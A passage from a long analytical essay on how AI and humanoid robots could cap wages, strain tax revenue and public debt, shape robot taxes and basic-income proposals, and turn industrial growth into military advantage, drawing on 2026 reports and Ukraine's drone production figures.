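These costs leave out the computing that controls the robot. Binder's estimates imply about $13,000 of computing equipment for each robot, which would add about 40 cents an hour if it also lasted five years.

Robots on sale in 2026 may be too expensive to hold down many wages. At $300,000, the price in Agility Robotics' large order, a robot as productive as a person would cost about $24 an hour on the same assumptions. If it were half as productive, as UBTech's founder said of humanoids in Chinese factories, it would cost about $47 to do an hour of a person's work.

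Working hours also explain why Binder's $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks. At $30 an hour, it has to replace 1,000 hours of paid work, or about six weeks of work around the clock. Binder describes the robot as substituting for a single worker, but a robot that took over only one 40-hour-a-week job would need 25 weeks to repay its price, before upkeep. Factories that run day and night could get the shorter payback, while a shop with one shift would get the longer one. Most firms would consider either a very good investment.

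The ceiling would start to push wages down only as the supply of robots caught up with demand. While good robots were scarce, their owners could rent them out for nearly as much as the workers they replaced had cost, so employers would save little by switching. About 60 million Americans work outside the cognitive occupations, and around 16 million robots working 7,300 hours a year could match their total hours. Building that many would take two or three years of world robot production at the rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030. In practice the country would need more robots, since restaurants and nurseries need most of their staff at the same times of day.

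Very fast growth would raise the ceiling somewhat. If investors could double their money in a year by building factories, they would expect a similar return from a robot. At an interest rate of 100%, the robot in the example costs $5.60 an hour instead of $2.36. But robots would also become cheaper to build as manufacturers gained experience, which would push the ceiling down.

A low wage in dollars doesn't necessarily mean a low standard of living. If robots cut the price of everything to a tenth, $2.40 would buy what $24 buys now. But robots can't make more land in the middle of a city, so rents might not fall along with the price of furniture and food. Workers who own their homes would be much better off than those who rent.

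### Work that people might keep

The ceiling applies only where customers and the law accept a machine. Binder, for instance, expects people to keep wanting human babysitters and singers. One of the main disagreements in the wider debate about AI and jobs is how much paid work of this kind would remain.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts economists and other experts into three camps:

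- The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Tawil quotes Korinek's view that labour could become optional for the economy, and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.
- The patient, such as Acemoglu, Narayanan and Kapoor, expect change to take several decades because AI makes unpredictable mistakes and organisations are slow to adapt.
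- The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. The investor Marc Andreessen trusts markets to achieve this, while the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson think that it depends on how firms and governments use AI.

The camps disagree partly about speed. When Tawil wrote in April 2026, those who expect slower change could cite a test of freelance projects that take people several days. The best AI system did acceptable work on only about 4% of them. METR has since estimated faster progress at Anthropic, which weakens their argument about AI's abilities. Their case now rests more on AI's unreliable results and how slowly workplaces reorganise.

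The other dispute is about what happens to the money that automation saves. The alarmed expect companies to spend much of it on more automation, while the excited expect much of it to go to things like construction, hospitality, personal trainers and crafts, which would create jobs. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted new industrial machines between 1994 and 2018. They used the machines to make new products and employed 23% more people as a result. Supermarket self-checkout is a less hopeful case. If one employee oversees four kiosks that replace four cashiers, three jobs disappear, and customers are unlikely to buy much more food.

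This debate is mostly about software, and many of its participants treat physical work as safe from automation. Tawil lists construction and food service workers, along with therapists and judges, among those who will probably be safe for the immediate future. Robots that could build and cook would remove much of that safety. The remaining jobs would mainly be those in which customers pay for a person's presence.

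Total pay from such jobs could still be high if the economy grew enough. If output grew tenfold, the labour share could fall from 60% to 6% and workers' total pay would still buy as much as before. But a fast-growing robot economy would reinvest most of its output. If people consumed only a fifth of it, they would have to spend 30% of their budgets on human work for workers to receive that 6%. The reinvestment that makes robots multiply quickly would therefore leave less demand for human services. Displaced workers would also compete for these jobs, so many people could have low pay or none even if total pay were high.

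Licences would protect a narrower group. A government can require a qualified lawyer or doctor to approve a decision, but this doesn't oblige them to employ junior staff. Tawil notes that top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives firms a strong reason to automate whatever the rules allow. Licensed professions could therefore still hire far fewer beginners.

People who own shares in robots or AI companies would have an income without a job, while those who own nothing would depend on wages or transfers. In the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. The economy could afford this because it gains almost three times what those workers lose. In a worse case they describe, AI replaces workers just as often but improves productivity less, and capital is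 slow to expand. Compensating cognitive workers would then take 84% of the economic gain.

### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

American unemployment fell by a tenth of a point to 4.0% in November 2026, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The rate fell even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. The unemployment rate can therefore understate job loss, since people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

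AI is only one possible reason for the weak hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. One economist Rainey quotes thought employers wanted to hire but could find few unemployed people.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). By comparison, about 0.84% of cognitive workers became unemployed each month in the 2010s, which would be about 840,000 people a month in today's workforce. Monthly layoffs attributed to AI have fallen recently, to about 1,200 in October, according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026).

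The count covers only layoffs that companies announced and publicly blamed on AI, as CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026) points out. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may automate without saying so. The count also leaves out people whom firms never hired. A Stanford study that Tawil cites found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, although researchers dispute how much of the decline AI caused. An August 2026 Stanford study estimated the shortfall at about 19%, according to Faisal's *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026).

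The low number of layoffs may not last. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until economic downturns. If firms do the same with AI, a calm job market is weak evidence that displacement will stay small. During a recession, it would also be hard to separate the jobs lost to AI from those lost to falling sales.

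Goldman estimates that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in its June report. This fits the expectation that AI will create physical work before robots can do it. Manufacturing and construction together added 21,000 jobs in November, while total employment fell. But the data-centre workers are not building robot factories, and many of their jobs will end when the buildings are finished. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure comes from company announcements and the construction figure is an estimate against a trend.

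An unemployment rate of 4.0% is compatible with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which start from the same point in mid-2026 and barely diverge until after 2027. Even in 2030, unemployment in the modest and substantial scenarios differs by only 0.7 percentage points, which an ordinary economic slowdown could hide. In Dean's scenario, unemployment is only 5% in 2028, long before the robot boom peaks.

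Pay would be a better early sign. If office work becomes cheap while manual workers are scarce, the wages of builders and mechanics should rise relative to those of office workers. The overall average wage combines the two groups, so it cannot be used to detect this change. It rose by 3% in the year to November, less than inflation of 3.7%.

The job figures contain almost no information about the later period, when robots are plentiful, because few humanoids work in factories or warehouses yet. The hourly price of renting a capable robot would be more informative. Once that price fell below manual wages and firms could rent as many robots as they wanted, those wages would come under pressure.

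## Taxes, public debt and spending when wages fall

If robots push wages down, governments will collect less tax from workers just as more people need help. Profits will rise, but the United States taxes profits less than wages. An economy can therefore grow while its government runs short of money, at least for some years.

### How revenue depends on the labour share

A government that taxes all income collects:

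(tax rate on labour × labour income) + (tax rate on capital × capital income)

Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%, national income is 100, and the labour share is 60%. Taxes on labour bring in 18 and taxes on capital 6, for a total of 24. If the labour share falls to 30% and national income stays the same, taxes on labour bring in 9 and taxes on capital 10.5, so revenue drops to 19.5. National income would have to grow by 23% to bring revenue back to 24, and that would leave no extra money for new support for displaced workers.

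In this example, the government loses revenue only because it taxes profits at a lower rate than wages. Each percentage point of national income that moves from wages to profits reduces revenue by 0.15% of national income.

The shift has been small so far. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Their share is on track to fall below half for the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929. But the Tax Foundation's similar figure for the previous quarter was 50.4%. At the rates in the example, a drop of 0.8 points costs the government only about 0.1% of national income.

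The gap widens if some profits escape tax or if new machines face an especially low rate.

| Case | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total | Growth needed to restore revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 18 | 6 | 24 | – |
| Labour share 30% | 9 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 23% |
| Labour share 30%, a third of profits untaxed | 9 | 7 | 16 | 50% |
| Labour share 30%, capital taxed at 6% | 9 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 82% |

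A tax rate of 6% is realistic for robots. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that new equipment that earns just enough to cover its funding costs will be taxed at about 6% over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). The rate for new buildings is about 21%.

The harm depends on timing. At 2% a year, income takes more than ten years to grow by 23%. At 15.4% a year, the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it takes about a year and a half, and if income doubles every year, it takes less than four months. If office AI spreads before robots do, job loss may well come before most of the growth. If the labour share halved over five years while income grew by 2% a year, annual revenue would end about 10% lower than it began.

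Growth in physical output may also raise less tax than expected, because governments tax income in money. If the robot economy doubled its output while prices halved, taxable income would stay the same. New roads and hospitals would cost the government less, but the interest on its existing debt would not fall.

A government could borrow until the growth arrived. If it lost revenue worth 4.5% of GDP every year for five years, borrowing to replace it would add 22.5% of GDP to the debt, ignoring interest. American federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP to about 124%, and a doubling of GDP would then cut it to 62%. This works only if lenders remain willing to lend and the growth comes.

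Even if growth arrives on time, it may not pay for much support at existing tax rates. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy in 2030 is about a third larger than it would be without AI, and the labour share is 45%. With tax rates of 30% on labour income and 15% on capital income, the extra revenue would equal about 5% of what total income would be without AI, while compensating office workers and other cognitive workers would cost about 12%.

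The economy could afford more, but only if the government changed its tax rates. In the example where the labour share halves and the economy grows by 23%, a capital tax rate of about 34% would pay for the usual public spending and restore workers' original after-tax income. Owners would still keep about two-thirds more than before if the higher rate did not discourage investment.

### Four scenarios for American public debt

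Dynan and colleagues examine how AI could affect the federal budget if Congress changed nothing. They start from the CBO's projection that debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output that firms get from a given amount of labour and capital. They give no probabilities for their four scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
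|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 16% | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% |

Debt falls further when the gains go to the richest fifth, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households. When the gains go only to capital, the extra economic growth is twice as large but the debt is no lower. Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15% on this capital income. They tax half of it at 10%, as the return on new investment, and half at 28%, as unusually high profits or the return on existing assets, then reduce the 19% average to allow for evasion. At the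 25.9% rate, debt would fall to 81% of GDP, lower than it is today.

Even in the scenario where everyone gains, the improvement in public debt may be overstated. Debt is 39 percentage points lower than in the CBO's projection, but higher revenue accounts for only two of those points. Thirty come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, existing retirees' pensions rise with prices instead of wages, so they would shrink relative to workers' incomes. Dynan and colleagues point out that Congress has tended to keep many kinds of spending steady as a share of GDP. If it did so again, much of the saving would disappear.

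All four scenarios are also mild compared with a robot boom. If workers would otherwise receive 60% of income, their share in the capital scenario falls to about 44%, but only because total income grows. Total pay hardly falls because the budget calculation leaves out the wages that displaced workers lose, whereas in the revenue example total pay halves. The scenarios show that growth can improve public finances while most people gain nothing, but they are a poor guide to a few years in which wages collapse before output starts to grow rapidly.

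### Taxes on capital, robots and consumption

The obvious response to a shift towards profits is to tax capital more. In the capital scenario, a tax rate of 25.9% instead of 15% lowers debt after thirty years by 45% of GDP. Congress could raise the corporate tax rate, or end the rule that lets capital gains escape income tax when the owner dies. A wealth tax would reach owners who rarely sell assets, but it is unclear whether the US constitution allows a federal one.

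Higher taxes may discourage investment or send it abroad. Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, use a model of 17 world regions in which automation speeds up tenfold and capital's share of American income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. They test a payment of $5,000 a year to every American. If the United States alone pays for it with a corporate tax, businesses leave, the tax base shrinks and every income group ends up worse off. Paying for it with a value-added tax or a progressive income tax makes the lowest-earning 76% of Americans better off and lowers GDP in 2050 by only 2–3%.

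The danger of losing investment would be greater in a robot economy. If capital doubles every year, half of all machines and buildings are less than a year old, so a country that drives away new factories soon loses most of its potential tax base. Land and mineral deposits are easier to tax because they cannot be moved. An agreement on taxes among large economies would also help, although governments competing to build robots would be tempted to undercut one another.

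In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Cabili's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund* (2026), the proposals include robot taxes, which are charges linked to the use of automated workers. OpenAI is concerned that automation could erode the wage taxes that help fund Social Security (the federal pension system), health care and food aid.

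One argument for a robot tax is that American tax law already favours machines over workers. Dynan and colleagues cite research that found this bias, and note that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15%. A robot tax would instead narrow the gap by making machines more expensive. It could also slow automation enough to give people time to adjust.

Another argument is that firms may automate more than is good for their own profits. Suppose each of 20 firms can replace workers who earn $100 with AI that costs $40. The workers spend their wages evenly across the 20 firms, so a firm that lays off its own workers saves $60 and loses only $5 in sales. If every firm does this, each loses $100 in sales and ends up $40 worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) analyses this problem and finds that better AI makes it worse, and that a planner would reduce automation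 even if it gave no weight to workers' welfare. The numerical example exaggerates the loss, because it assumes that neither the firms' owners nor their AI suppliers spend their gains on these firms' products, and that selling less doesn't reduce costs.

But a tax on machines makes firms produce less efficiently, so standard tax theory favours taxing what people earn or spend. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a robot, which is hard when a car factory contains everything from humanoids to conveyor belts. And the tax would do little to save jobs if robots became as cheap as they could, because a robot that costs $2.40 an hour would need a tax of more than 400% to cost as much as a worker paid $13 an hour.

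A tax on robots alone might not raise much. Robots and data centres together make up less than 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even a 100% sales tax on both would raise less than 2% of output. To replace lost wage taxes, the government would have to tax the profits of all automated production, which amounts to a tax on capital.

Taxes on consumption avoid some of these problems. Owners pay when they spend their gains, including gains made before the tax existed, but pay no tax on profits they reinvest in factories. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, expect governments to rely more on such taxes as capital's share of income approaches 100%. An exemption for modest spending could protect poorer households.

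People in a fast-growing robot economy would consume little of what it made. If they consumed a fifth of output, a consumption tax that raised a tenth of output would take half of what they spent. Such a tax would let robot production keep growing, but it would raise most of its revenue later, and displaced workers might need support before then. A capital tax would raise money sooner but slow growth.

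### Public funds and basic income

Governments could also share in the new industry's profits by owning part of it. OpenAI proposes a national wealth fund that would hold stakes in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI. AI companies would pay for part of the fund, and every American would have a financial interest in it. The Citizen's Dividend in *AI 2040* has a similar purpose.

Dynan and colleagues describe several advantages of public ownership. A later Congress could cut a tax rate with a narrow majority but would find it harder to give away the public's shares. Companies also have many ways to avoid tax on their profits, but they do so to leave more for their shareholders, who would now include the public. And people might see dividends as income they were entitled to, as retirees see Social Security.

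However, the fund would need money to buy its shares. If the government borrowed it, the fund would come out ahead only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. The government could instead ask companies to pay a one-off tax in shares, but to limit the tax to AI companies, it would have to define what counts as one. Politicians might also press the fund to favour particular businesses. Putting the shares in individual accounts would reduce that pressure, but people who were allowed to sell their shares might do so too early and lose the later income.

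A fund that bought shares before a boom could eventually replace a large part of many people's wages, but it would help little during the first wave of job losses. If the fund were worth $1 trillion and paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $150 a year. If its value then doubled seven times, the same 5% would give each person about $19,000.

For that early period, OpenAI proposes benefits that expand automatically when measured job losses from AI pass a set level and shrink as the labour market recovers, so that support doesn't have to wait for Congress to act. But counts of layoffs due to AI are unreliable, so a trigger based on total unemployment would be easier to apply. The plan also includes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay and, as The Decoder reports, higher capital gains taxes for top earners. OpenAI has an interest in how governments treat its industry, and many readers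 doubted its motives, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

Existing programmes suit people who can find other work. American unemployment insurance usually pays about half a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Until 2022, a scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade also offered wage insurance. Those aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that this raised employment and earnings in the short run. Neither kind of insurance would be enough if machines could do most of the jobs people might move into.

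A universal basic income would cover everyone, but Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Many Americans would also prefer paid work. In a survey about a future with very few human jobs, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult.

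Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI would have to become for a share of its profits to fund a smaller payment of $12,000 a year to each adult. The payments would cost about 11% of GDP. With the public share of profits at about 15%, roughly today's effective corporate tax rate, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Raising the public share to 33% would cut this to about three times.

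The calculation for today's tax rate cannot be right. In Nayebi's model, the payment is affordable if:

public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of GDP ≥ 11%

With a public share of 14.5% and operating costs that take half of the profits, the government receives 7.25% of all capital income. Even if capital income made up all of GDP, this would fall short of the 11% of GDP needed for the basic income. Nayebi's formula reaches that target by letting capital income grow to about 150% of GDP, which is impossible. Under these assumptions, better AI alone cannot pay for the basic income, and the government would have to take a larger share of the profits. A public share of 33% could be enough, but only once capital received two-thirds of GDP.

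Nayebi also finds that a monopoly would make a basic income easier to fund, because it would earn larger profits. But those profits would come from higher prices, so part of each person's basic income would go back to the monopoly.

### Whether weak spending would stop the robots

Lost wages could also slow robot production by leaving firms with fewer customers. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) describes such a slump in a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices have fallen by 38% and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Federal revenue is 12% below the CBO's projection.

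In the story, companies lay off office workers and spend much of the savings on AI. The layoffs reduce consumer spending disproportionately, because white-collar employees account for about three-quarters of Americans' spending on non-essentials. As sales fall, companies replace more workers with AI to protect their profits. Defaults on loans to software companies and doubts about mortgages then deepen the recession.

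In this account, the AI boom continues despite weak demand. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs have fallen, but its AI spending has quadrupled. AI suppliers could therefore prosper early in a recession, but this cannot continue indefinitely, because a company can cut each salary only once and still needs customers.

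*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the large trading firm Citadel Securities, is the most detailed reply. It points out that owners spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them, and that if AI raises total output, somebody must be buying it. A lasting slump would therefore require machines to replace nearly all workers while governments did little to help and investors found few uses for their profits. Citadel Securities also expects heavy demand to raise the price of computing power until people are cheaper for some tasks, which would slow the layoffs.

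The accounting argument is correct but proves less than Citadel Securities suggests. Total spending always equals total output, even in a recession, when both fall together. The argument rules out an economy that keeps producing more goods than anyone buys, but not the recession in Citrini Research's scenario, in which GDP shrinks in early 2027 while each remaining worker produces more.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times mostly sided with the scenario's critics but thought the Engels' pause could support a milder version of it. During that pause, output kept rising while wages lagged, so it is a precedent for workers missing out on growth but not for a collapse in demand.

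In theory, better automation can lower output even when there are plenty of buyers. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy with a single firm, which faces no competition for customers or workers. The firm owns a fixed amount of machinery, which it can use with or without workers. Each machine produces more with workers, but the firm then has to pay wages.

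Improvements in the automated method change nothing until it reaches a critical level of productivity. The firm then soon replaces all its workers, and output falls by about 40%. Before the switch, the firm paid out about 46 of every 100 units it produced in wages and kept 54 for other costs and profit. Afterward, it produces about 60 units for every 100 it used to produce and keeps them all. Output returns to its old level only when the automated method is about twice as productive as it was when the switch began.

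This result depends on assuming a fixed amount of machinery, and with some settings output doesn't fall at all. Barkan presents the model as a counterexample to the assumption that higher productivity must raise output, not as a forecast. An economy that doubled its machinery every year would make up a 40% loss in about nine months. The model is therefore most relevant to the first months of automation, before factories have time to build more machines. But even a brief fall in output could cause hardship or a financial crisis.

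Whether weak consumer demand could stop robot production depends on who else is buying. Ignoring taxes, suppose workers spend all their wages and owners spend half their profits. With national income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, households spend 80, so investors and the government have to buy the other 20. If the labour share falls to 30%, households spend 65, and investors and the government have to buy 35. If they still buy only 20, firms cannot sell everything they make, so they cut production and jobs.

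A robot boom would need much more investment than that. Binder's one-year doubling time assumes that owners reinvest almost all output, so households would have to consume less. When displaced workers stop buying cars, the steel and factory space become available for robots, so lost wages would speed up the build-out as long as investors expected it to be profitable. Factories that make machines for other factories can grow this way for years, but investors still need to believe that somebody will eventually want the output. Owners might want it for themselves, and governments might buy it for public services or defence.

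The risk of a slump is greatest early on, when AI can replace office workers but robots cannot yet do much physical work, because companies would save on wages faster than they could find good uses for the money. Dynan and colleagues also warn that if income shifts to rich households, which save more, demand could be too low even outside recessions, but they do not model this.

Governments can replace lost household income quickly if they choose to. Citrini Research notes that the United States accepted deficits of about 15% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, but everyone expected that emergency to end. If wages never recovered, the government would need a lasting source of revenue. In Citrini's scenario, the parties are still arguing in 2028 over a tax on AI computing.

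Low unemployment in late 2026 is weak evidence about a crisis that the story places mostly in 2027 and 2028. Interest rates would be a more useful sign. In Citrini Research's scenario, the rate on ten-year government debt falls from 4.3% to 3.2% as investors begin to expect weaker consumer spending. Benzell and Ye instead expect returns on investment to rise sharply, because companies want more capital than savers provide, and Binder's boom begins with shortages of machinery and builders. If large job losses came with rising inflation-adjusted interest rates and more orders for machinery, investment would probably be replacing consumer spending. If rates and machinery orders fell together, the loss of customers would be limiting robot production.

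## How industrial output becomes military power

If households had less to spend, governments could become some of the robot economy's largest customers, and much of what they bought might be weapons. Binder points out that war planners paid for Leontief's input-output tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. But a factory adds to military power only after a government converts it, produces weapons that work against a real enemy, and supplies them to soldiers or machines that can use them.

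### From civilian factories to weapons

Civilian industry can most easily switch to making weapons that share parts with civilian goods. Small attack drones need electric motors, batteries, cameras and computer chips, and so do robots. An analyst quoted by Army Technology (2026) praised Ukraine for turning commercial equipment into military systems. Explosives are harder to supply this way because few civilian factories make them. Ukraine's top commander said Russia planned to make 7.3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026 and 7.8 million drone warheads (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*, 2026). A robot economy that doubled its output of motors but not of explosives would soon have more drones than it could arm.

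How long conversion takes depends on the weapon. Ford's Willow Run plant took three years to reach a rate of one bomber an hour, while Ukraine's drone manufacturers needed about a year to establish themselves. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2025), these manufacturers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion because they had to reorganise production and had little experience of mass-producing drones. In 2023 they made a profit of 4.6 billion hryvnias on revenue of 44 billion. Profit is only an indirect sign of successful conversion, since government grants and orders contributed to it.

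Funding might not delay the conversion of factories to military production by much. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that by 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla. An AI developer could therefore buy the factories it wanted to convert. General-purpose robots would also speed up conversion, because the same arm can assemble a car or a drone. But new moulds, presses and explosives plants would still take time to build.

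The weapon then has to work against an enemy who adapts. When jamming cut the radio link between pilots and their drones, manufacturers made drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. A stockpile can therefore lose much of its value within months. Fast growth in output reduces this problem, because if output doubles every year, half of all drones ever made are less than a year old.

Weapons also need operators, whether human or machine. Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 ground robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before, as Zadorozhnyy reports in *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. Ukraine has also agreed to share battlefield data with Britain to develop swarms of AI-controlled drones. Binder expects such automation to go much further, until a small country with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous country without it. In the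 current war, machines have reduced the need for soldiers in some roles but not removed it.

### What mass-produced drones have achieved in Ukraine

Ukraine turned to FPV drones in 2023 because it was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). By the start of 2026, more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPV drones a year. The army had been on course to receive only about 3 million in 2025, so orders and funding probably limited supply more than factory capacity did.

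*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it measures deliveries rather than production. It implies that deliveries were doubling in a little over six months, compared with 33 months for the world's drone output before 2026. The defence ministry gave much of the credit to foreign support, so the growth depended on allies' money as well as Ukrainian factories.

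Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures in Rushton (2026), *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*. In September, drones caused about 70% of Russia's casualties. Drones now threaten anything within about 20 kilometres of the front, and tanks have become rare there because much cheaper drones can find and destroy them.

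These figures come from one side in the war. The ministry says it has video of every hit, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to report as many hits as possible. TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* also cautions that such numbers are hard to verify during fighting.

Even on Ukraine's figures, most drones miss or never reach a target. Ukraine made four to five million drones in 2025 and recorded 819,737 successful drone strikes, about one for every five or six drones made. In December 2026 the defence reporter David Axe put drone use at about 25,000 a day. At September's casualty rate, that would be about 23 drones for each Russian soldier killed or severely wounded.

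The front in Ukraine has barely moved. *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why* (Axe, 2026) cites an estimate that Russia gained six square miles in the four months since August. Another group of analysts thinks Russia lost about 100 square miles in three months. Drones have made it very hard for either army to advance, which has helped Ukraine more because it is mostly defending.

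A country with less industry can therefore use cheap weapons to hold off one with more, at least with help from allies. British factories are due to make interceptor drones designed in Ukraine, and Germany plans to mass-produce other Ukrainian designs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. But the war is weak evidence about the AI scenarios, because in those one country makes several times as many weapons as its rival, while Russia's planned output of FPV drones is close to Ukraine's capacity.

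### What a head start is worth

When output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a fourfold lead, and a general formula shows how this changes with the head start and the doubling time. Suppose two countries start with the same industrial base, B, and double it in the same time, T, but one starts h years earlier. After t years, the leader has B × 2^(t/T) and its rival has B × 2^((t − h)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the leader's relative output:

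2^(h/T)

If output doubles every month, a country with a four-month lead produces 16 times as much as its rival. In the slow branch of Dean's scenario, America is four months behind when China's robot economy starts doubling every month.

| Head start | Doubling in 20 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.01 | 1.26 | 16 |
| 1 year | 1.04 | 2 | 4,096 |
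| 2 years | 1.07 | 4 | 17 million |

The largest numbers in the table are not realistic, because the conditions the formula depends on would stop holding long before a country produced 17 million times as much as its rival.

One condition is that both countries start with the same industrial base. If the rival's base is b times the leader's, the leader's relative output is 2^(h/T)/b. Dean expects China to have four to ten times as many robots as America. If output doubles every year, America would need a two-year head start just to cancel out a fourfold Chinese advantage, and a 3.3-year head start to cancel out a tenfold one.

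The formula also assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader. If captured robots or stolen designs cut the rival's delay from two years to one, the leader's advantage falls from fourfold to twofold. One theory holds that power goes to the country that monopolises innovation in a new industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that this theory does not fit the first two industrial revolutions or the later competition between America and Japan. Ding gives more weight to how widely a country spreads new technology through its economy. An American company could therefore build the first capable AI while China gained more from using it.

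Finally, the leader can lose its advantage if growth runs into a limit. Suppose each country has enough energy and land to expand its industry 100-fold, and its industry doubles every year. The leader reaches the limit after 6.6 years. A rival that started two years later reaches it after 8.6 years, and the leader's fourfold lead disappears. But if both countries depend on the same scarce resource, the leader could take most of it first and make its advantage permanent.

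A production lead of this kind would also let the leader sustain an arms race with a smaller share of its output. If the leader produced four times as much as its rival, and the rival devoted 40% of its output to arms, the leader could match that spending with 10% of its own and have a larger share left to invest in growth.

### China and the possible advantage of authoritarian states

China's industrial base gives it a way to recover from losing the race to develop advanced AI. Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, and China has far more industrial robots than the United States. Once it had capable AI, it could use that AI in more factories.

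In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI but still win industrial dominance, because such states might expand industry faster. A government that does not face free elections can hold down consumption for longer and overrule people who object to a mine or power station. Data on most countries over the past 200 years also suggest that industrialisation may be one of the few areas in which autocracies have done better than democracies.

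Even a moderate difference in reinvestment could cancel out a head start. Suppose industry doubles every year if a country reinvests all its net output. A democracy that reinvested 60% would double its industry in 20 months, and an authoritarian rival that reinvested 90% would do so in just over 13. If the democracy started two years earlier, it would have 2.3 times as much industry as its rival when the rival began, but the rival would catch up four years later.

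An authoritarian government's power to restrict consumption does not guarantee it a military advantage. Democracies can also restrict consumption in an emergency, as the United States did when it stopped making civilian cars during the Second World War. Allies can pool their output, and America's allies include several large manufacturing countries. An authoritarian government might also direct robots to build the wrong things, with nobody free to point out the mistake.

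### Whether one country could outgrow the world

The head-start formula gives the leader a fixed multiple of its rival's output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, examines a case in which the multiple keeps increasing. If larger economies grow faster, for instance because they gain more experience in making machines, an economy that starts at size Y₀ follows this path:

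Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

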